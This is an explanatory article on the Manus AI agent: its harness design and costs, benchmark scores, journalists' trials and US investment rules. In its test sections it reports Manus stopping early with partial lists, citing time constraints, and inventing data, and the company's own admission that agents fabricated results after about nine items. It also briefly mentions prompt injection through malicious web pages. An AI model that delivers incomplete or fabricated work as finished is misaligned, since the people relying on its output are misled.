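The context receives 54,000 different tokens, but the model reads them repeatedly, for a total of 1.475 million. The cache reduces the bill by about 87%. The example leaves out the tokens the model writes, any charge for storing text in the cache, and the virtual computer. Even so, the $2 per task that Chinese press reports mentioned in March 2025 lies between the example's two cost totals.

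To get the lower price, the harness must keep the beginning of the context identical from step to step. Ji says a common mistake is to put the current time, to the second, at the top of the instructions. This changes the first lines at every step and brings the cost of the task in the calculation above back to nearly $4.43. The harness must also add new text only at the end and write the parts of each record in the same order every time. Some providers require developers to mark where the reusable text ends. A company that runs its own models on several machines must send all of a task's requests to the machine that holds the cache.

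The drawback is that the agent can't easily remove useless material from its context. If a useless 10,000-token web page enters the context after step 10, the model processes it 40 more times. That adds about 15 cents to a 59-cent task, even with the cache.

### Tools, files and the to-do list

A model with a long list of tools picks the wrong one more often. Manus's list was likely to grow, because users were starting to connect their own services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models access to outside tools. Ji's team tried loading tools only when a task needed them, but tool descriptions sit near the front of the context, so changing one made nearly everything in the cache unusable. At step 40 of the example, the model would have to read 44,000 tokens at full price, which would cost 13 cents instead of less than two. The history also still contained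 calls to tools that had been removed, which led the model to make invalid calls or invent tools.

To solve this, the team left every tool description in place and blocked the tools that were unsuitable at a given moment. A model writes by choosing each token from a set of scored candidates, so software can rule out a tool by making the tokens in its name impossible to choose. The harness can get much the same result by writing the first few characters of the model's reply itself. If those characters begin a call to a tool whose name starts with "browser_", the model can only complete the call with a browser tool. The harness could likewise make Manus answer a new message from the user before taking any action.

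A blocked tool still takes up as much of the context as a usable one. In Chroma's *Lance Martin on the Current State of Agents*, Martin, an engineer at the software company LangChain, mentions an MCP connection to GitHub whose 35 tools take up about 35,000 tokens, seven times the entire starting context in the example. Someone also has to write the rules for when to block which tools, which is a little at odds with the team's slogan, "less structure, more intelligence". According to Pandaily's *Chinese Team Unveils AI Agent, Manus*, the team believed that abilities such as deep research and coding would emerge from a strong model in a flexible system without anyone designing them as features.

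Results cause more trouble than tools, because a single web page or PDF can be very long. Many models in 2025 could accept 128,000 tokens or more, but Ji wrote that their performance tended to fall well before the limit. Cutting old text is risky because nobody can tell at step 10 which details will matter at step 20. Manus therefore used the files on its virtual computer as memory. It saved notes and results there. The harness could remove a web page from the context if it kept the address, or a document if it kept the file's location.

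Manus could in principle recover the removed text by opening the page or file again, but that takes another tool call, the model has to recognize that it needs the text, and a web page may have changed in the meantime. Removing old text also breaks the rule about only adding at the end, so the harness loses the cache from the point of removal on. Removal is worthwhile only when the shorter context will save more over the remaining steps than is lost with the cache. Ji speculated that file-based memory might one day suit state space models, a faster kind of model that is weaker at looking back over long texts.

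Ji explained that the to-do list's real purpose was to steer the model, though people watching Manus tick the boxes could take it for a progress display. Over 50 steps, a model may drift away from the request, because it tends to use the beginning and end of a long context better than the middle. Manus rewrote todo.md as it finished each item, which put the goals back at the end of the context.

This turned out to be the most wasteful of the six methods. Ji discussed it again in October 2025, according to Zhang's *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus* (this Zhang is a listener, not the company's Zhang Tao). He said that in March or April, perhaps a third of the actions in some tasks were updates to the list. Because the model rereads all the earlier steps at each new one, those updates account for more than a third of the tokens it reads. In the illustrative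 task, going from 50 steps to 33 would cut the tokens read by more than half, from 1.475 million to 693,000.

### Errors and repetition

Ji advised keeping a failed action and its error message in the context, though a programmer's instinct is to delete them and try again. Keeping them makes the model less likely to repeat the attempt. The instructions on GitHub fit this approach. After a failure, they require the model to check the tool's name and inputs, then try a repair, then another method, and to ask the user for help only after several approaches have failed.

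Keeping errors in the context uses tokens at every later step, and it probably helps more when the errors are informative. A message that names the missing column is useful, but ten identical reports that a website is down are mostly clutter. Ji considered recovery from errors one of the clearest signs of a real agent, and complained that most benchmarks test agents under ideal conditions.

Ji's last method concerns a risk created by the agent's record of its own actions. Developers often put a few worked examples into a prompt because models imitate them well, a technique called few-shot prompting. The agent's record has the same effect, even when no one intends it. In Ji's example, Manus was reviewing 20 résumés. After handling several in the same way, it repeated similar actions on the rest, even when a candidate called for something different, and it sometimes made things up.

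To break the repetitive pattern, the harness slightly varied the record's templates, phrasing, order and formatting. Such variation is hard to combine with the cache, which needs identical text, but it can work if the harness varies each entry when adding it and never changes that entry again. The variation still makes the system less predictable and its faults harder to trace, and Ji did not say how much it improved the reviews. Within two weeks of the essay, Butterfly Effect released a feature that largely avoided the problem by giving each résumé to a separate agent.

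### From one agent to hundreds

That feature was Wide Research, which Butterfly Effect released on 31 July 2025, at first for subscribers to its Pro plan. A user could ask for a comparison of 50 business schools, for example. The main agent divided the request into 50 parts, gave each to a subagent, and combined the results. According to Manus' *Introducing Wide Research*, every subagent was a complete general-purpose Manus. Other systems often divided the work among agents with fixed roles such as manager, coder and designer.

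The company explained the reasons more fully in Manus' *Wide Research*, an article published in October 2025. When one agent researched many items in a row, it did careful work on the first five, became more generic on the next three, and began to fabricate from about the ninth. The company attributed this to the context filling up and to the models' training. Models learn mostly from short conversations, so they hurry to finish when their own output gets long. A subagent that starts with an empty context and researches only one item avoids both problems.

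The company had a feature to sell and published no measurements with this account, but the admission is striking because it describes how the company's own product behaved in ordinary use. VentureBeat's *You’ve heard of AI deep research tools* relied only on the launch announcement to infer that many agents would be faster and better than one.

Splitting a job can save tokens as well as time. In the illustrative calculation, one agent that takes 50 steps reads 1.475 million tokens. If five agents take ten steps each, they read 475,000 in total, because none of them builds up a long history. But each subagent needs its own setup, and the main agent has to divide the work and merge the results. Subagents could not communicate with each other, which stopped one agent's mistake from spreading but also stopped them from comparing results. If the main agent misinterpreted the request, all the subagents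 would repeat the error. The company advised against using Wide Research for fewer than ten items, or for work in which each step depends on the last.

In the webinar, Ji said the difficult part was getting results back in a consistent form. The main agent first defined the columns, and software forced every subagent to submit its answer in that format, so the results fitted into one spreadsheet. He also said subagents could share the main agent's virtual computer, but according to the company's article, each one has its own. These may be different arrangements within the same feature.

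### A simpler harness and new versions

By October 2025, Ji's team had rebuilt Manus five times since the launch. He said the biggest improvements had all come from simplifying the system and "trusting the model a little more".

Manus removed the to-do list, among other parts, and gave the plan to a separate planning agent, which the executor called like any other tool. Schmid (2025) says in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, a summary of the webinar, that the old list had wasted about 30% of tokens, but Ji's figure was a third of actions.

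The team also cut the model's tool list to between 10 and 20 basic functions, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. Other abilities, including speech recognition, file converters and connections to users' own services, became ordinary programs on the virtual computer. The instructions listed the common ones by name, and the model could run a program's help command to learn how it worked. For heavy calculations, Manus wrote Python scripts that called data services directly. This solved the problem of the overcrowded tool list better than blocking had, because a new ability added almost nothing to the context until a task used it. However, the harness could not check a script's format as strictly as a tool call's, and it was harder to show users what a program was doing.

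The system's handling of long contexts did become more elaborate. Manus now kept a full and a short version of every action and result. When the context approached the length at which quality usually fell, between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, the harness replaced the oldest half of the actions with their short versions. It kept recent actions in full, because the model would otherwise imitate the abbreviations and produce incomplete calls. If this freed too little space, a model summarized the history by filling in a form with fields for the user's goal, the files it had changed and the point it had reached. Before the model did this, the harness could save the complete history to a file that Manus could search later.

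Ji was less confident about security. He said "everything is dangerous" when a sandbox is connected to the internet, because a malicious web page can contain text that the model mistakes for instructions. Manus checked outgoing traffic for secrets such as access keys and asked the user to confirm sensitive operations. Butterfly Effect relied partly on the protections that Anthropic and Google were building into their models against attacks through the browser.

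The company presented some of this work as version 1.5 on 16 October. It said that the average task now took 3 minutes and 43 seconds, down from 15 minutes and 36 seconds earlier in the year, according to Notebookcheck's *Manus 1.5 AI lands to let you create full-stack web apps*. Manus also reported a 15% gain in quality on its own tests and a 6% rise in user satisfaction. The speedup can't be credited to the new harness alone, because the underlying models had changed since April and users may have been giving Manus different tasks. Version 1.5 could build web applications with databases and user accounts, and a cheaper Lite version was open to everyone. Both were new versions of the agent, not AI models as Notebookcheck called them.

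Version 1.6 followed on 15 December, two weeks before Meta's purchase of the company was announced. It could build mobile apps and had a canvas where users could edit images by pointing at them. A stronger agent, 1.6 Max, had a new planning system, and every subagent in Wide Research now ran on Max. Manus said that Max raised user satisfaction by 19.2% in a double-blind test, in which neither the users nor the testers knew which version was which. That is a better method than comparing averages from different months, but the company did not say how many people took part.

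Manus 2.0, released in September 2026, has another new harness, Cascade, which loads specialized tools only when a project needs them. In one setup the company tested, Cascade used 23.2% fewer tokens and cost 32% less to run, according to *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email* (Constantin, 2026).

### Was it only a wrapper?

The March disclosure let critics argue that Manus relied on other companies' technology. TBPN Digest (2025), which summarizes a technology talk show, described Manus on 10 March as built "entirely" on Claude Sonnet, with 29 tools and Browser Use around it. That description omitted the Qwen models Ji had named the same day, but it was right that Claude was the most important component. The virtual computers also came from a supplier, and anyone could now read Manus's instructions and try to build a copy.

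Ji based his defense on his experience with Magi. Each round of training and testing its models had taken one or two weeks, which limited how fast the product could improve. With Manus, the team could release an improvement within hours. Ji also wrote that Manus should benefit from progress in models rather than be left behind by it.

In October he added that even training an existing model further was a trap for a company like his. Such training works best with a fixed set of tools, but after MCP arrived, Manus had to work with almost any tool instead of a short list. A model trained on the old list would have been a poor fit, and training for every possible tool would mean doing the work of a foundation model company.

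His team had dropped Qwen for this reason. Ji said in the webinar that Manus no longer used any open models, which anyone can download and run, because they cost more overall despite seeming cheaper. An agent rereads so much text that caching affects its cost more than the basic price does, and the big providers ran better caches than his company could build. Manus may already have stopped using Qwen by July, when Zhang Tao left it out of his description of the company's models.

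By October Manus used models from several companies. Ji preferred Claude for coding, Google's Gemini for images and other media, and OpenAI's models for difficult mathematics. He found that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, sometimes produced interesting ideas when planning. The team also tested weaker and stronger models in the same harness. If the stronger model did much better, the harness was not limiting it and would probably benefit from the next generation of models too. A laboratory that sells its own model has less reason to work this way. The decision not to train a foundation model also mattered legally later, when an American fund wanted to invest.

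Running the same model through the same task can cost $4.43 or 59 cents, depending on how the harness, the software around the model, arranges the text. That difference counters the charge that Butterfly Effect, which built Manus's harness, had done little work of its own. Even TBPN Digest concluded that competent teams who connected standard models to browsers and databases were outperforming companies that offered only the models.

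The stronger objection is that Manus depends on models from companies that could compete with it. Switching between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI protects Manus if one of them falls behind or raises its prices, but it does not help much if all of them build the same product, a risk that Sacra pointed out. Ji called Anthropic's models the best choice for agents, and Anthropic was also selling Claude Code. In the webinar, Martin pointed out to Ji that Anthropic can train Claude to work well with the tools in its own harness, while Butterfly Effect can't train Claude to work with the tools in Manus. Ji replied that the model companies were already doing such training for everyone, which is true of general skill with tools but less so of skill with one particular set.

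If Manus improved whenever his team simplified it by removing something, then some of its early advantage came from making up for weaknesses that newer models no longer had. An outsider can now build the basic loop with much less effort than it took in 2024. Models do not replace the more ordinary parts of Manus, such as the thousands of virtual computers that start on demand, the data services the company has already paid for, and the choice of a suitable model for each step.

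The term "wrapper" fairly describes where Manus got its intelligence, but it understates how much work the product took. Since September 2026, Butterfly Effect has offered the wrapper separately from the model. With a feature called Flex, users connect their own account with a model provider, which bills them directly for the model, according to Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026). They pay Manus only for the other services and computers a task uses.

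## What tests of Manus found

When Butterfly Effect launched Manus, the company's main evidence that the agent worked was scores from its own run of the GAIA benchmark. Within days, journalists were trying Manus on their own errands. Better evidence came in October 2025, when two American organizations published results for Manus and five rivals on 240 freelance projects. Manus ranked first, completing six of them well enough for a client to accept.

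### The GAIA scores

Researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT created the GAIA benchmark to test AI models on questions that ordinary people find simple but the models find difficult. Most new benchmarks at the time were getting harder for both. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) reported in *GAIA* that people answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15% correctly.

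One of the easier questions asks how many patients enrolled in a clinical trial on acne and a stomach bacterium, according to a US government website. The assistant has to find the trial on the site and read off the number, 90. A harder question comes with a photo of a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the federal standard, as listed on Wikipedia in 2020. One of the hardest starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The assistant must identify the one who looks smaller, find the group of astronauts he belonged to, and work out who in that group spent the least time in space and for how many minutes.

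The three levels roughly follow the number of steps a question requires. Level 1 takes up to five steps and few tools, Level 2 five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 long sequences of steps, according to *AIOS* (2024), a paper on software for running agents. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report on another agent, explains that each question has a single correct answer and a response counts only if it matches. This makes scoring quick and requires no subjective judgment, but it ignores how the assistant reached its answer, so a lucky guess scores higher than careful research with one wrong digit.

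At launch, the company published a chart comparing Manus with OpenAI's Deep Research and with the best earlier results. The table below gives the published percentages, and the last column shows Manus's lead as a number of questions.

| Level | Questions in the public set | Manus | Deep Research | Earlier best | Manus's lead over Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 86.5% | 74.3% | 67.9% | 6 or 7 questions |
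| 2 | 86 | 70.1% | 69.1% | 67.4% | 1 question |
| 3 | 26 | 57.7% | 47.6% | 42.3% | 2 or 3 questions |

Both agents' scores are "pass@1", meaning one attempt at each question, and Manus ran in its standard mode. Liu (2025), in *New Chinese AI Agent Manus Is Said to Beat OpenAI's Deep Research*, called GAIA a third-party evaluation system. The questions did come from a third party, but no third party ran this test.

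The chart compared the Manus team's own test results with Deep Research scores that almost certainly came from OpenAI's own tests. Weighted by the number of questions, the Deep Research scores average about 67.4%, which matches the overall 67.36% that Steel.dev, a site that tracks agents' results, lists from OpenAI's launch post. eWeek's *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI’s?* nevertheless reported that the team had measured Manus "directly against OpenAI".

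GAIA kept the answers to 300 questions secret for an official ranking and published the answers to the rest. Butterfly Effect probably used the questions with published answers, since 57.7% corresponds to 15 out of 26. A developer can tune an agent using published answers, and an agent with a web browser may find them online. There is no sign that Butterfly Effect exploited this, but a score on the secret questions would have been stronger evidence.

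The public set is also small. Manus's overall score works out to about 73%, which puts it roughly ten questions out of 165 ahead of Deep Research, and the two practically tied on the largest level. OpenAI had also run Deep Research 64 times on each question and taken the most common answer, which raised its score to 72.57%. Steel.dev makes the gap look much bigger by listing Manus's Level 1 score, 86.5%, beside Deep Research's overall score, 67.36%.

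Later independent tests suggest that Manus's result was good for its time, if accurate. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many agents under the same conditions, tested 14 models on the 165 public questions in two general-purpose harnesses. It did not test Manus. The highest score it lists is 64.8%, for Claude Opus 4, which came out two months after Manus. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ji's team was only testing when Manus launched, scored 64.2%. A harness built around one product could plausibly add nine points, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that Manus's did.

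The chart supports only the conclusion that Manus was about as good as Deep Research at looking things up and calculating a short answer. Ji had promised more in the launch video, where Manus delivered rankings, reports and websites, none of which GAIA grades. GAIA also excludes by design actions that change something on a website, such as uploading a file or posting a comment, so a perfect score would not show that an agent could place an order online.

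### A reporter list, a flat and a chicken sandwich

Ji described Manus as "truly autonomous", according to Fortune (2025). The journalists who tried it in the first week had to step in often.

Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review gave Manus three tasks. She first asked for a list of notable reporters covering technology in China. Manus returned five names and five "honorable mentions", with examples of work for some people but not for others. When she asked about the gaps, its reply cited time constraints. After Chen insisted on a thorough job, Manus listed 30 reporters with their outlets and notable articles. Some of the employers listed were out of date, and Manus corrected them when she asked it to check. The task took a little over an hour.

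Her second task was to find a two-bedroom flat in New York with a spacious kitchen, some kind of outdoor space and a major train station within a short walk. Manus took "outdoor space" to mean a private terrace or balcony and excluded everything else. After she explained, it produced a wider selection, sorted into groups such as best overall and best value. This took less than half an hour.

The third and largest task was to nominate 50 people for the magazine's annual list of innovators under 35. Manus studied earlier lists, then spent three hours searching university websites, award announcements and news articles, and returned three candidates. When Chen pressed for all 50, it supplied them, but some institutions and fields were heavily overrepresented. She gave up after a warning that performance might decline if she kept adding text.

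Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch asked Manus for actions more than research, and got worse results. He told it to order a fried chicken sandwich from a well-rated restaurant that would deliver to him. Manus crashed after about ten minutes. On a second try it found a suitable sandwich but could not complete the order or provide a checkout link. When he asked it to book a business-class flight from New York to Japan, it offered links to airlines and fare search sites, some of them broken. It also failed to reserve a restaurant table, and it stopped with an error half an hour into building a fighting game.

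Business Insider set Manus two tasks and found invented data in the result of one.

Some of these failures had little to do with the agent's design, and more servers would fix them. Butterfly Effect was short of servers that week, and a crash followed by a better second attempt is consistent with an overloaded service. A company spokesperson told TechCrunch that the closed test was meant to stress the system and find such problems.

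Blocked pages were a more lasting problem. Many news sites charge for access or show visitors a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Chen could take over the browser and solve the puzzles, but many sites still blocked Manus for suspicious activity. Manus had similar trouble getting access to academic papers in the third task. Property listings are mostly open to anyone and neatly organized, which probably explains why the flat search went fastest. Ordering and booking are harder than reading pages because the agent also needs an account and a way to pay, and site owners have good reason to be wary of automated customers.

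Manus also took shortcuts, giving Chen five reporters instead of 30 and three innovators instead of 50. In both cases, it seems to have stopped once it had something to hand in, a tendency the company later admitted in its article on Wide Research. Chen could correct this because a short list is easy to notice.

Invented data is harder to catch than a crash. Someone who receives a full spreadsheet has no particular reason to doubt any one row, and checking every row may take as long as doing the research. The one fabricated result in Business Insider's test is therefore arguably more worrying than all the crashes in TechCrunch's, although two tasks are far too few to estimate how often Manus invented data.

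The testers also chose quite different tasks. Chen concluded that Manus did best on narrow research tasks on the open internet, of the kind a capable intern could finish in a day. Wiggers mostly asked it to buy and reserve things. Neither repeated the tasks often enough to measure a success rate, and Manus changed a good deal over the following months.

### Six projects out of 240

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, designed a test closer to the work promised in the launch video. In their Remote Labor Index, an agent is given a job that a freelancer has already completed and is graded on whether a client would accept its version.

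For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers with verified accounts on the freelance marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past projects. After checking these and adding some work from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 fields. Each consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. Half the projects had taken a person more than 11.5 hours, and a few over 100. The median price was $200.

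In one project, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a differently cut stone. The freelancer has to deliver a new 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Other projects require a floor plan, an animated advertisement or a video game.

The agents received the brief and the files and were told not to ask questions. Three trained evaluators then compared each result with the professional's, and the majority decided. To pass, the agent's work had to satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. Evaluators forgave small flaws if the human version had similar ones. The three agreed 94.4% of the time. The researchers rechecked every pass, and two of them also graded 50 random projects and found none that the evaluators had failed unfairly.

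| Agent | Projects accepted, of 240 | Share accepted | Elo score | Value of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 509 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | 468 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | 441 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | 436 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | 454 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 411 | $210 |

A lead of one project could easily be luck. The Elo scores are a better guide to the agents' order because they also count partial success. Evaluators compared two agents' versions of the same project and chose the one closer to something a client would accept. Manus's 41-point lead over Grok 4 is real but small, and means that evaluators would prefer its work about 56% of the time. Every agent scored far below the human professionals, whose score is fixed at 1,000.

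Most of Manus's work for the test dates from June 2025, before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released. A product built on other companies' models therefore did slightly better than newer models from the same companies. This is some of the best outside evidence that Butterfly Effect's engineering added value. But Manus and ChatGPT agent were finished products with their own harnesses, while the other four were models that the researchers ran in general-purpose harnesses. A harness better suited to those models might have reversed the order. GPT-5, for example, completed four projects in one harness and two in another.

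The index is also an especially hard test for an agent like Manus. Video, 3D design, graphics, games, audio and architecture are among the largest fields in the index. The researchers left out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects, and work that requires talking to the client. Someone who used Manus mainly for research reports would probably have had a success rate above 2.5%. Across all the agents, the accepted projects were mostly sound editing, logos and advertisements, reports, data collection and interactive charts.

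The rejected work often had obvious faults. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, damaged or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some submissions had more than one of these faults. The figures cover all six agents, and Mazeika and colleagues do not give separate ones for Manus. In one project, the client asked for an eight-minute video and the agent submitted one lasting eight seconds. In others, a house looked different from one picture to the next, or a floor plan did not match the client's sketch.

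### How far the index has moved since

Manus's score is now very old by the standards of the field. The highest published result has risen about sixteenfold in a year.

| Result reported | Leading agent | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
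| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Progress was slow in the first few months. In June 2026, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who had helped create the index, said she did not expect agents to improve quickly, according to 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026). In July, the best score nearly quadrupled. By 22 October, Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, ranked Opus 5.5 just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 20.8%. The November figure comes from Anthropic, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

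By comparison, scores for newer versions of Manus hardly rose. Version 1.5 again scored 2.5%, and 1.6 Max scored 2.9%, or seven projects, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. In July 2026, 1.6 Max ranked sixth, behind four Claude entries and one from OpenAI. Butterfly Effect had reported higher quality and user satisfaction with both versions. The two findings are compatible, because a user may be pleased with a better draft that a paying client would still reject. Manus 2.0 came out in September, after that ranking.

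Part of the rise comes from better working conditions. In 2025 an attempt could cost at most $30, and the average was $2.34. For the July 2026 results, agents had up to 24 hours per project, a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5), more than 30 professional programs for design, video and sound, and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a second agent that criticized each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. Nobody knows how Manus would have done in 2025 with the same help. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both had $50 budgets in July and scored 6.3% and 8.3%, so conditions alone can't explain the 15.8% for Fable 5 or the scores above 20% that followed.

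### Why the best agent failed nearly everything

A ranking only compares the agents with each other. When the runner-up completes five projects, six are enough to win.

The pass standard also gives no credit for completing part of a job, and most of these jobs have many parts. Suppose a project has ten requirements and an agent has a 70% chance of meeting each one. If the requirements are independent, the agent will meet all ten in less than 3% of projects, even though it meets seven on average. At 90% reliability, it would complete 35% of projects. Real requirements are not independent or equally hard, but the calculation fits both Manus's low score and how quickly scores later rose. It also fits Sehwag's description of agents in 2026, which she said could manage pieces of a job but had trouble understanding the brief, finishing every component and fitting the components together.

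Poor quality was the most common fault in the 2025 results, so they don't support 商傳媒's claim that the problem was this lack of reliability and not the quality of the work.

Both problems get worse when an agent can't judge its own work. A failed command gives the agent an error message to work from, but a child-like drawing or a robotic voice-over does not. To notice the fault, the agent has to open the file, look or listen, and know roughly what a professional would deliver. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to this inability to check and correct work, especially in architecture, games and websites.

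The Center for AI Safety found the same weakness when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It set the judge's standard so that the overall pass rate for four older agents, including Manus 1.6 Max, agreed with the human evaluators' rate. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge can see only by opening the model in the right program.

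In the July 2026 results, agents were no less likely to succeed at jobs that had taken a professional longer. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. A general agent takes on all of these jobs, and its user can't easily tell in advance which ones its models are bad at.

Scores on the index have risen, but they still do not show that an agent can do a real job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expected progress on the index to go along with real usefulness. But they noted that its projects are well defined and largely self-contained, while ordinary work often is not. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, their colleague Hong (2026) gave six leading models tasks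 from Epoch's own work in November 2026. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's general ranking, met the standard the group expects of its employees.

Because the index forbids questions, it tests work without supervision, which is what Ji had advertised. Chen, by contrast, gave Manus feedback. Her list of reporters would have failed such a test when it had only five names, but it became useful after she complained. Sehwag recommends using the agent this way, as an assistant whose work a person checks at each stage. The user then has to know what a good result looks like and spend time asking for it.

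## American investment and the move to Singapore, April to July 2025

After the launch, several local governments in China wanted to invest in Butterfly Effect, but the founders declined because they feared that ties to the Chinese state would bring scrutiny in Western markets. *Will Beijing meddle in the Meta-Manus deal?*, a note on the later sale by the research firm Trivium China, lists this refusal among the early moves that made the company easier for an American buyer to take over.

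On 11 March, less than a week after the launch, Butterfly Effect announced a partnership with the Alibaba team that makes the Qwen models. The two teams planned to rebuild all of Manus's functions on open Qwen models and Chinese computing platforms, according to San Yan Pro's *Manus cleared Weibo, official website shows 'unavailable in your area'* (2025). A Chinese version could not use Anthropic's or Google's models because their terms ruled out China. The company would then have had separate products for China and the rest of the world.

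### Benchmark's $75 million

On 25 April, Bloomberg reported that Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, had led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect at a valuation of about $500 million. SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup behind Manus reportedly raises $75M in funding* (2025) notes that the new valuation was five times the previous one. Most people on the waiting list still could not use the product.

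If the $500 million valuation included the new money, the investors received 15% of the company. In *Benchmark Invests in Manus*, an investor writing for Interconnected guesses that Benchmark put in about $60 million, which would be a 12% stake, and that earlier backers supplied the rest. Benchmark partner Chetan Puttagunta joined the board.

Chambers points out that Butterfly Effect later confirmed the $75 million and the board seat but not the valuation. In the same announcement, the company dated the investment to "prior to our launch", although the press first reported it seven weeks after the March release. The company may have been treating May, when it opened registration to everyone, as the launch.

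Benchmark had been an early investor in eBay, Twitter, Uber and Snap, so its support offered a young company more than money. One reason the US government gave for restricting investment in Chinese technology was that American investors also bring prestige, management advice and useful contacts.

### What the outbound investment rules cover

President Biden ordered the restrictions in August 2023, and they took effect on 2 January 2025, less than four months before the Benchmark deal became public. The full text is in the US Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies* (2024). The program is often called "reverse CFIUS", after the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, although no committee approves each deal in advance. American investors must determine for themselves whether a deal is banned, requires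 notifying the Treasury or falls outside the rules. The draft rules gave them 30 days after completing a deal to notify the Treasury.

The rules apply only if the company receiving the money counts as Chinese and does certain kinds of work. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters, place of registration or principal place of business is in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. Its principal place of business is where managers mainly direct its activities.

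A company registered and run elsewhere still counts as Chinese if Chinese people or companies together hold at least half of its shares, votes or board power. Chinese citizens count toward that half wherever they live, unless they are also citizens or permanent residents of the United States. The rules also cover a foreign parent company if it has a stake in Chinese companies that do the listed work and those companies account for more than half of its revenue, profit, investment or running costs.

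For AI, the listed work depends on what a system is for and how much computing went into training it.

| What the American investor must do | AI work by the Chinese company |
|---|---|
| Not invest | Developing AI solely designed or intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance |
| Not invest | Developing AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the data is mainly biological sequences |
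| Notify the Treasury | Developing AI designed for military, intelligence or surveillance use among other things |
| Notify the Treasury | Developing AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots |
| Notify the Treasury | Developing AI trained with more than 10²³ operations |

Work that normally requires only a notification leads to a ban if the company is on one of several American blacklists.

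Whether the rules cover an investment in a company like Butterfly Effect depends largely on whether the company "develops" an AI system. The definition of an AI system includes any application that runs on a model, so a wrapper qualifies. But a company that builds on someone else's model "develops" AI only if it does something like designing or substantively modifying that model. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further) does not count by itself if the company uses the result only internally and non-commercially. The law firm Pillsbury's guide, *Treasury Outbound Investment Final Rule*, warns that the Treasury had not defined exactly what "internal, non-commercial use" meant.

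### The lawyers' two arguments

Several American law firms told Benchmark that the rules did not cover the investment, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). They made two arguments, either of which would have been enough if correct. The first was that Manus was a wrapper whose maker did not develop its own AI models. The second was that the company was not technically Chinese, because its parent was in the Cayman Islands and it had employees in the United States, Singapore and Japan as well as China.

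The Cayman argument looks weak against the text. Registration abroad does not help a company whose managers work in China, and the founders had not yet moved in April 2025. Ownership also weakened the argument, because the new investors received only about 15%, and most of the rest probably belonged to the Chinese founders and to investors such as Tencent and HSG. Even without those two facts, the provision on foreign parents might have applied, since the parent probably spent most of its money on engineers in Wuhan and Beijing.

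The Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) concludes that Manus "apparently" fell under the rules before the investment, because it was a China-based company operating in China. This answers the Cayman argument but not the argument about the type of work Manus did, since the rules don't cover a Chinese company that does none of the listed work.

The argument that Manus was only a wrapper is much stronger. Butterfly Effect could not alter Claude, the main model in Manus, and building a harness around a model does not count as developing one under the rules. The argument is harder to make for Qwen, which Ji Yichao's team had trained further for Manus. The exemption for internal use could not apply because the company sold Manus.

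Training the Qwen models also took enough computing to exceed the level for notification. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a model) for each token of text. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models at the time, needs about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, more than seven times the level for notification. A model with 72 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text needs about 7.8 × 10²⁴, still below the level for a ban.

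Ji did not say which versions his team had used or how much it had changed them. The definitions also don't make clear whether a company that modifies a model must count the computing that went into the original. Benchmark's lawyers knew about the fine-tuning, according to Semafor, and evidently thought it too minor to count. They had a strong case that the investment was legal, and a weaker but reasonable one that Benchmark did not have to report it.

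The Treasury estimated that preparing a notification of an investment would take about 50 hours and cost only $11,000 to $14,500 at its assumed rates. But the form requires the investor to explain what makes the company Chinese and which sensitive work it does, and Benchmark had little reason to sign such a statement about a company that wanted to look international.

### The Treasury's questions and the critics

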